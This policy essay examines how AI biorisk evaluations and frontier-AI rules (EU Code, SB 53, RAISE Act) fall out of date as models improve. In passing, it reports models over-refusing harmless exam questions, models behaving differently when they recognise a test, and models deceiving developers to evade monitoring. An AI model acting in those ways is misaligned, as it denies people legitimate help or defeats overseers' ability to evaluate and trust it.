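In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised the government not to restrict open-weight models for now. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and be prepared to act.

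The agency framed its decision around marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add to what closed models and existing technology already make possible. Experiments with an internet-only group address only part of that question, because they measure what a chatbot adds to a search engine, not what open weights add to closed models. OpenAI tested a closed model, and RAND did not name its two chatbots, so outsiders could not tell whether RAND's result applied to open weights.

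The models in RAND's experiments were also about a year old when the NTIA report came out. That may not have mattered much for a decision about the open models of mid-2024, which trailed the best closed ones. It would matter far more if someone cited the same experiments in 2026 to defend releasing a much stronger open model. The NTIA's advice to keep collecting evidence was the right protection against that mistake, as long as it was followed.

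METR (2026), in an essay by a co-author of a later laboratory trial, argues that the harm from being wrong about a model's risk depends on whether its release can be reversed. If a trial finds that a closed model needs stronger safeguards, its developer can add them, and a few months at higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely. This reasoning doesn't hold when the developer can't undo the release. On this view, a finding of little added risk should count for less, and expire sooner, in a decision about open weights than in one about a closed model.

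The RAND experiment was also treated as authoritative for a long time. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, written after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, still called it "the most rigorous empirical study to date". That may have been fair when the page was written, since few others had run a controlled experiment, but the RAND study hadn't tested the models that were current by then.

### The 2025 decisions on safeguards

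AI companies had relied on biology question tests to show that their models were safe to release. As long as a model did worse than experts, a company could argue that it was unlikely to add much to biological risk. This argument stopped working in early 2025, when, according to METR, OpenAI's o3 model scored higher than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Models soon outscored experts on most other biology benchmarks too.

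In 2025, RAND published a very different assessment from that of its 2024 experiment. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argued that models could already guide a motivated user through developing a biological weapon. They based this on examples of what the models would explain, not on a controlled comparison of people with and without access to them. The two studies do not strictly contradict each other, because they tested different models and used different kinds of evidence. But anyone who cited RAND on the question after 2025 had to specify which study they meant.

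In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, called ASL-3, because of concerns about biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed its danger threshold, but it could no longer rule this out. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that a novice could use the product to cause severe harm.

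These decisions reversed the burden of proof. In 2024 the lack of a significant effect counted as a reason not to restrict models, but in 2025 companies added safeguards because they could not prove the models were safe. Both are reasonable responses to uncertainty, and neither required a new measurement of how much chatbots help real people. The difference in 2025 was that the companies' tests could no longer rule out the danger.

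According to METR's essay, filters that block dangerous requests probably take teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waits for a trial to find danger may have nothing ready. Using filters early also lets developers reduce the number of harmless questions their systems refuse. Such refusals are a real problem. Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, an academic test, though the figure doesn't show how many it had some reason to avoid.

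### The 2025 laboratory trial

A stronger test of practical help was under way by then. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that the research group Active Site ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus. Seventy-seven could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 could use only the internet. They worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so safeguards can't explain the results.

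| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Same task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row was the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had fixed in advance. It shows no benefit from AI, but nine successes in total are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, about 17% of people with AI would complete the work, compared with 6.6% of those without. Even if AI had doubled the success rate, the expected result would have been about ten successes against five, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

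Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at four of the five tasks and at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In the cell culture task, it succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less confidence than a planned one. The cell culture result was statistically significant only among participants who attended regularly. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend.

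The participants' experience helps explain why strong benchmark scores didn't lead to finished work. The models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for some tasks, but often gave wrong technical details for a task that required exact ones. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine, though doing so might have helped them find their mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

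### Whether later models overtook the finding

Another February 2026 study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, had a more worrying result. It gave novices biosecurity problems to solve at a computer, with either several AI models or only the internet. Those with AI consistently did better, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts, according to Scale Labs, which helped run the study. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) describes this study and the laboratory trial as the two most rigorous attempts so far to test the risk empirically.

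The case that the 2024 finding has expired rests mainly on the difference between earlier and later studies of people working on written tasks. RAND and OpenAI found no significant benefit from 2023 models, while Zhang and colleagues found a clear one with later models. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, which weren't identical, but a large part of it is probably real progress. The laboratory trial doesn't contradict this view, because its pooled estimate leans towards a benefit and its participants were beginners at both biology and using AI. More practised users, or better software built around the same models, might have achieved more. The trial also didn't test whether AI helps trained scientists. According to METR's essay, a study of expert teams would be much harder to run, and OpenAI's small 2024 result had hinted at a larger gain for experts than for students.

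The opposing case is that question tests greatly overstate how much AI helps in practice. Existing biology benchmarks mostly contain short problems with known answers. They leave out manual skill, unfamiliar equipment, long procedures and the many small decisions in which a beginner can go wrong. Most of the specialists and experienced forecasters whom the trial's organizers consulted expected AI to help more than it did, and several lowered their estimates of the current risk afterwards. Their reaction is good evidence that they had relied too heavily on benchmark scores. If a company or government had treated o3's higher score than the virologists' as a measure of what amateurs could do, it would have made the same error.

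Both sides have a point because "chatbots add little" covers two claims. For written work, it was out of date by 2026 at the latest. For novices completing difficult laboratory work, the 2025 trial supported it better than RAND did, since RAND did not test the question. The old studies therefore suggested the right answer about laboratory work, at least up to mid-2025, but without good evidence for it. Neither they nor the trial can be evidence about the models of late 2026 in either setting.

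Using METR's doubling time to update the trial's results would also be a mistake, because nothing suggests that AI's help in a laboratory grows in step with the length of software tasks that models can complete. That length would have grown about twelvefold between the end of the trial and early December 2026 if the 131-day pace had held. The trial's more lasting contribution is the result for the group without AI. Researchers had disagreed about how much a novice could do with the internet alone, and later trials can use this result as a baseline if their tasks and participants are similar.

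### Six months from test to publication

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it 180 days later, on 18 February 2026. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models came out during the eight weeks of testing, so the results were already slightly dated before analysis began. At METR's 131-day doubling time, the software time horizon of leading models would have grown about 2.6-fold over those 180 days.

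Advice to policymakers has similar delays. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) appeared in January and summarises an expert discussion from June 2025, the month the trial began. The experts could not have known the trial's results, which came out a month after the report.

METR's essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and using benchmarks to check individual models in between. The main obstacle is a shortage of people who can run the trials, rather than money. The Active Site trial took a team of four more than a year of full-time work. It cost $1.9 million, compared with estimates of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and adding another model to a trial is cheap once the participants are in place. If trials ran twice a year and each took 180 days to publish, the newest results would always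 be between six months and a year old. By Epoch AI's estimate of their overall lag, open-weight models could match the models in a trial before its results came out. Faster publication would help with that, but models that can recognise a test may also behave differently in it, which weakens the results however soon they are published.

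## How frontier AI rules handle ageing evaluations

Virginia wrote a test score into its law on police face recognition, but governments that regulate frontier models have mostly avoided doing so. They instead place duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, a set amount of training computation, and leave most of the testing to those developers. Over time, the threshold may no longer identify the most capable models, and the test results may no longer describe what people can do with those models. Lawmakers have paid more attention to updating the threshold than to the age of the results.

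The European Union's AI Act imposes special duties on developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with "systemic risk", which roughly means frontier models. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) describes how developers can meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but regulators will assume a company that follows the Code complies with the Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The main American texts are the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

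| Rule | What it fixes | What triggers a new test or report | Who can change the numbers | How long a result can stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, threshold rules | 10^25 training operations | A model reaches the threshold, or the European Commission designates it | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or Council objects | No set period |
| EU Code of Practice | No capability score; companies define their own risk tiers | Material changes to a model, its tools or its use; serious incidents; doubts about earlier tests | Each company, for its own tiers | Six months for a company's most capable models, with exceptions |
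| California's SB 53 | 10^26 training operations; $500 million in yearly revenue for the fuller duties | Release of a new or "substantially modified" model | The Legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | No set period |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two numbers | The same | The Legislature; a new state office can recommend changes and add reporting duties | No set period |
| Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, as SB 53 governs them | Capability thresholds that each company chooses | Criteria that each company chooses | The company, which must publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | No set period; the company reviews the framework yearly |

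### Updating the compute threshold

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite reaching the threshold. The Commission can also designate other models as posing systemic risk. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons, but neither article sets a deadline for the Commission to reassess a model it has not classified as posing systemic risk.

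Training computation is only a rough guide to ability, and it gets rougher over time. As companies buy more computing power, models that are no longer near the frontier pass 10^25 operations. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed halved every year, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 after three years and four months, and a model with that ability could fall well below the Californian threshold. Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models from the rules, but it would also exempt more of these efficient ones.

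Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a way for companies to rebut the presumption. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (February 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although companies were about to release tens of models above the threshold. The threshold was still 10^25 in September.

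The legal procedure doesn't explain a delay of that length. Article 51 of the EU AI Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. Chapter XI requires it to consult national experts first, and then gives the Parliament and the Council three months to object, which either can extend by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the change can take effect sooner. But "when necessary" sets no deadline, so the Commission can postpone the decision for as long as it considers the old threshold tolerable.

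In its February list, the Commission also gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. This could matter as much as the threshold itself, because the Commission uses those criteria to designate dangerous models that the compute test misses. A higher threshold would make it depend on them more.

California considered a faster method and rejected it. An earlier version of SB 53 let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. Lawmakers removed this power, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. Instead, the Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, and the Legislature must pass a new law to make any changes.

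SB 53 also directs the department to consider whether developers can find out before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Both points favour computation over test scores, because a company can estimate its computation in advance but can't know how a model will score before the model exists. Even an outdated compute threshold is therefore somewhat useful as a first filter, if officials can add the models it misses. The EU has that power, but SB 53 doesn't give it to any Californian official.

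### When a developer has to test again

SB 53 and the RAISE Act tie their main disclosure duties to model releases. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. A large developer, with yearly revenue above $500 million, must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

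Neither law defines "substantially modified". Each large developer defines it in its public frontier AI framework, which must also explain how the developer sets capability thresholds. California can therefore enforce only the re-test triggers that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set for themselves. It can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow a framework, and New York can seek up to $3 million for repeat violations.

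This gives companies a reason to promise little. A commitment to test "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a commitment to run a new test after every measured rise in ability. Publishing the frameworks offers some protection, since competitors and journalists can compare them. But a company has 30 days to publish a material change, so it could release a new model under weaker terms before anyone outside knows about them.

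Under either state law, the assessment of an unchanged model can stay in place for years. The yearly review applies to the framework, and a company could complete it without testing anything. New York also requires large developers to renew a disclosure statement every two years, but it covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not its test results.

Both laws are stricter about models that companies use internally. Every three months, large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from such use. In California the developer can specify another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state office has to agree to it. The word "any" leaves some doubt about whether a company must do a new assessment each quarter or only report the ones it has done.

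The EU Code has the most detailed terms on ageing evaluations. Its signatories give regulators a Model Report that explains why they consider a model's risks acceptable. They must update the report when something materially undermines that explanation, such as further training, new tools, more computation during use, a serious incident, or evidence that the old tests were misleading. For its most capable models on the European market, a company must also update the report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities and conditions of use haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe to one already assessed.

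The Code also requires companies to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. That standard becomes stricter as testing improves, without anyone amending the text. The drawback is that a company can't be sure which methods will satisfy a regulator next year.

The Commission has been able to demand information or order a recall only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. By then most of those models will be far behind the frontier, though people may still be running downloaded copies of the open-weight ones.

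### How far a result can fall behind

Suppose that a measure of capability doubles every D months and officials renew their information every R months. Just before renewal, the old figure is too low by a factor of

2^(R/D)

SB 53 requires a framework review at least once a year, so R is 365 days. METR's January 2026 estimate of the doubling time for software tasks was 131 days. At that rate, the length of the tasks that leading models can do would grow by a factor of 2^(365/131), or about 6.9, in a year. If a company's framework assumed in January that leading models could do tasks that take a person two hours, the figure would be nearly 14 hours by the next January. With METR's older estimate of seven months, it would be between six and seven hours.

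| Interval | Where a rule uses it | Factor with 131-day doubling | Factor with seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | Summaries on internal use, California and New York | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Six months | Model Report updates, EU Code | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| One year | Framework reviews, California and New York | 6.9 | 3.3 |

These are the largest errors in each interval. With a 131-day doubling time, the factor is 2.6 halfway through the year. Delays in testing and publication add to the interval. A six-monthly result that takes two months to prepare is eight months old just before the next one appears, which raises the factor from 2.6 to 3.6.

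The calculation applies to statements about leading models in general. A single model's abilities don't double every 131 days if its developer doesn't change it, and California requires a new report when a more capable successor is released. The yearly interval matters more for a framework's assumptions, such as which tests are hard enough to be informative or how much help an attacker could get elsewhere. The doubling time covers only software tasks, not biology.

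A sevenfold error may not matter if the original result was far below any dangerous level. What counts is how many doublings remain before the measure reaches the level at which a company has promised stronger safeguards:

time left = D × log2(danger level / measured level)

With a doubling time of 131 days, a model line at one eighth of the danger level would reach it in three doublings, or about 13 months, while one at half the level would reach it in a little over four months. A yearly test would probably be adequate in the first case and much too infrequent in the second. METR (2025) published a template for company frameworks, based on the EU Code, with a section for estimating when models will reach higher risk tiers. Companies could use those estimates to decide when to test next, although a sudden jump in ability would make the doubling-time calculation too optimistic.

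### Expiry dates and regular audits

An expiry date would bar a company or agency from relying on a result after a set period, even if no one had noticed a change. The EU Code's six-month update comes closest among the rules in the table, but unchanged models are exempt. That exemption is reasonable if the old test was thorough. If evaluators have since found better ways to draw out a model's abilities, the old result can be wrong even though the model is the same, and the Code then requires an update.

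Several American proposals rely on audits. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in the country, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The auditor will check whether the company complies with the law's framework requirements, so it could find a company fully compliant even if its main capability test was two years old, provided the framework allowed that.

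The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). This schedule could keep pace with frontier models better than yearly audits, but only if auditors check the age of the evidence as well as the paperwork.

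Some tests are much harder to repeat than others. A company could repeat a software evaluation like METR's every four months, but it couldn't run a laboratory trial with novices, like the 2025 one, twice a year for every model.

The main objection is that short expiry dates would favour tests that are quick to repeat, and in biology the quick tests are the question sets that overstated how much AI helped novices in the laboratory. A better rule might set a short period for automated tests and a longer one for human trials. Regulators would also have to decide what happens when results expire. They could order a company to limit access to a closed model until it had new results. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, so the rule would have to require recent results beforehand.

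### A standing public series

A public test series like NIST's would keep developers from choosing which year's results to publish. The natural US body to run one for frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. In a policy blueprint published in June 2026, a frontier developer proposed making CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models and measuring whether AI systems can improve themselves, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

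Such a series would cost more to keep useful than NIST's, because frontier models soon become too capable for their tests, and scores from a replacement test can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Evaluators could partly solve this by running both the old and new tasks on a few models, so that readers could relate the two sets of scores. They would also need to keep some tasks secret, or developers might train on them.

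Publishing evaluation results is harder when the subject is dangerous. A table showing which models give the best help with a biological weapon could help an attacker choose one, just as a table of face recognition errors helps buyers choose a product. The evaluator could publish broad levels and dates and share the details only with governments. Outsiders would have to trust the evaluator more than they have to trust NIST, whose charts let readers check its conclusions.

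A public series can also lead developers to focus on whatever it ranks, as NIST's rankings did with missed matches. If CAISI ranked models by ability alone, companies would have more reason to improve their rank than to make their models safe. CAISI would therefore need to report safeguards as prominently as capabilities.

### Testing again when tools or prompts change

A model can become more useful to an attacker without new training. Its developer may connect it to a search engine, write better instructions for it, let it try a problem several times, or build software that splits a long job into steps. A test of the model without these additions could therefore be accurate when published but understate the risk a month later.

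Rules based on training computation don't capture improvements that come from better prompts or tools. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, so repeated training can push a model over the limit, but a new search tool adds nothing to the count. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification creates a new model. For companies that modify someone else's model, the guidelines from the European Commission (2025) suggest drawing the line at a third of the computation used to train the original, which better prompts or tools alone would not reach.

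The Code deals with the problem more directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's requirements with the published practice of eight AI companies. Evaluators must match what likely misusers could do and how people will use the model, for example by adjusting tools, prompts, fine-tuning and computation per answer. In one example of good practice from the comparison, a developer used flexible limits on answer length in cybersecurity tests and reported results over five attempts in some weapons tests.

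Testing with strong tools from the start is probably the best part of this approach, because it delays the point at which a result understates what the model can do. If evaluators give a model better tools than ordinary users have, later product updates may not raise its abilities above the tested level. But strong tools make each evaluation more expensive, and the result is still limited by what the evaluators think to try. People who download an open-weight model will build things that its developer never tried.

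Companies can fairly object that they change prompts and tools too often to run a full biology evaluation after each change. The Code limits the duty to material changes but leaves companies to judge which changes are material. It could help if companies ran a short automated test after every update, and a full evaluation only if the score rose by more than a set amount. That amount would have to be public for this to be much better than trusting the company's judgement.

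### Incident reports

An incident report describes something a deployed system did, so it doesn't depend on whether an earlier test was realistic. It can also arrive quickly, since developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. An imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens the limit to 24 hours in both states.

Reporting incidents burdens developers less than repeated testing, but the laws define incidents narrowly. Under both state laws, unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Many events that would show an evaluation to be wrong are near misses, and companies don't have to report most of them.

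The EU has had trouble with its definition of a reportable incident. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing software, and a breach of an Australian government health portal the next month. OpenAI did not report the first, and it hasn't said whether it reported the second to the EU's AI Office. The institute thinks legal uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason. A regulator can't tell from a lack of reports whether the models are safe, the definition is too narrow or companies are staying silent.

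Incident reports also come too late for the worst outcomes. Waiting for an incident is not an acceptable way to find out whether a model can help someone start an epidemic. Incident reporting works better for frequent, limited harms such as computer intrusions, where one case can lead to new tests before a more serious one occurs.

### Rules that don't depend on scores

Some provisions of SB 53 make sense whatever the latest evaluation found, so they don't need updating when benchmark scores rise. They protect employees who warn about serious dangers, prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk, and require large developers to explain how they secure unreleased weights.

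CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on rules built around published safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. This argument is persuasive for any requirement that a legislature would otherwise have to write as a number. A statute that listed particular tests in 2024 would probably have included some that models had mastered before the law took effect.

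The objection to relying on publication is that it sets no minimum standard. A large developer can publish a weak framework, follow it and still comply with most of SB 53. An earlier California bill that failed, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits and tied penalties to the cost of a model's computation. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 53 dropped the audits, capped each penalty at $1 million and removed requirements to disclose details of testing. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

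Removing the testing details also makes outdated results harder to spot. To judge in December whether a result from March still applies, a reader needs to know when the company tested the model and with which tools. Requiring developers to report the test date, the exact version, the tools and the time allowed would add very little work for them, and it wouldn't force legislators to choose a passing score. New York's office may be able to add such a requirement, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting duties.

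### Stability and lobbying

Companies plan large models many months ahead, and a rule that changes during training can make that planning worthless. SB 53 reflects this concern by favouring definitions that developers can apply before training. Rule changes may hurt smaller developers more than large ones, because they have fewer lawyers to follow each amendment. Frequent changes also make it harder for a regulator to compare companies or prove that one broke the rules.

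A statement issued with the final EU Code, available on artificialintelligenceact.eu, recommended reviewing the Code's safety chapter at regular intervals, such as every two years, so that companies would know when to expect changes. Two years would be far too long to rely on a capability result, because a capability that doubles every 131 days would grow 48-fold in that time. A two-year interval is more defensible for the Code's text, because companies would keep updating their Model Reports between reviews. Companies can plan around a fixed duty to produce recent evidence, even though the evidence keeps changing.

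Fast updating also gives interested parties more chances to influence the thresholds. France and Germany presented a higher EU threshold as relief for their own companies. Independent experts also wanted a revision, so the two governments were not necessarily wrong, but the case shows how hard it can be to separate a technical correction from a favour. An official who can change a threshold alone is easier to lobby than a legislature that has to vote in public, which is an argument for California's decision to take that power from the Attorney General.

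Slow procedures also attract lobbying, because the winner keeps the result for longer. The developer's blueprint of June 2026 proposed turning several state laws into federal law and barring states from adding their own. It appeared in the week that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. The Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. At METR's 131-day doubling pace, software time horizons would grow more than 300-fold in three years. That extrapolation is too long to trust, but the rules of 2026 may still not suit the models of 2029.

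One way to limit lobbying is to agree on how to update the threshold before anyone knows whom the next update will favour. A law could, for example, set the threshold each year at a fixed fraction of the computation used for the largest known model, and require officials to publish a reason for departing from that formula. Companies could predict the threshold fairly well, and lobbyists would have to argue against a published formula. But the formula would track only the growth in computation. It would raise the threshold as the largest models grew, even while better algorithms made smaller models more dangerous, so officials would still need the power to designate a capable model below the threshold.
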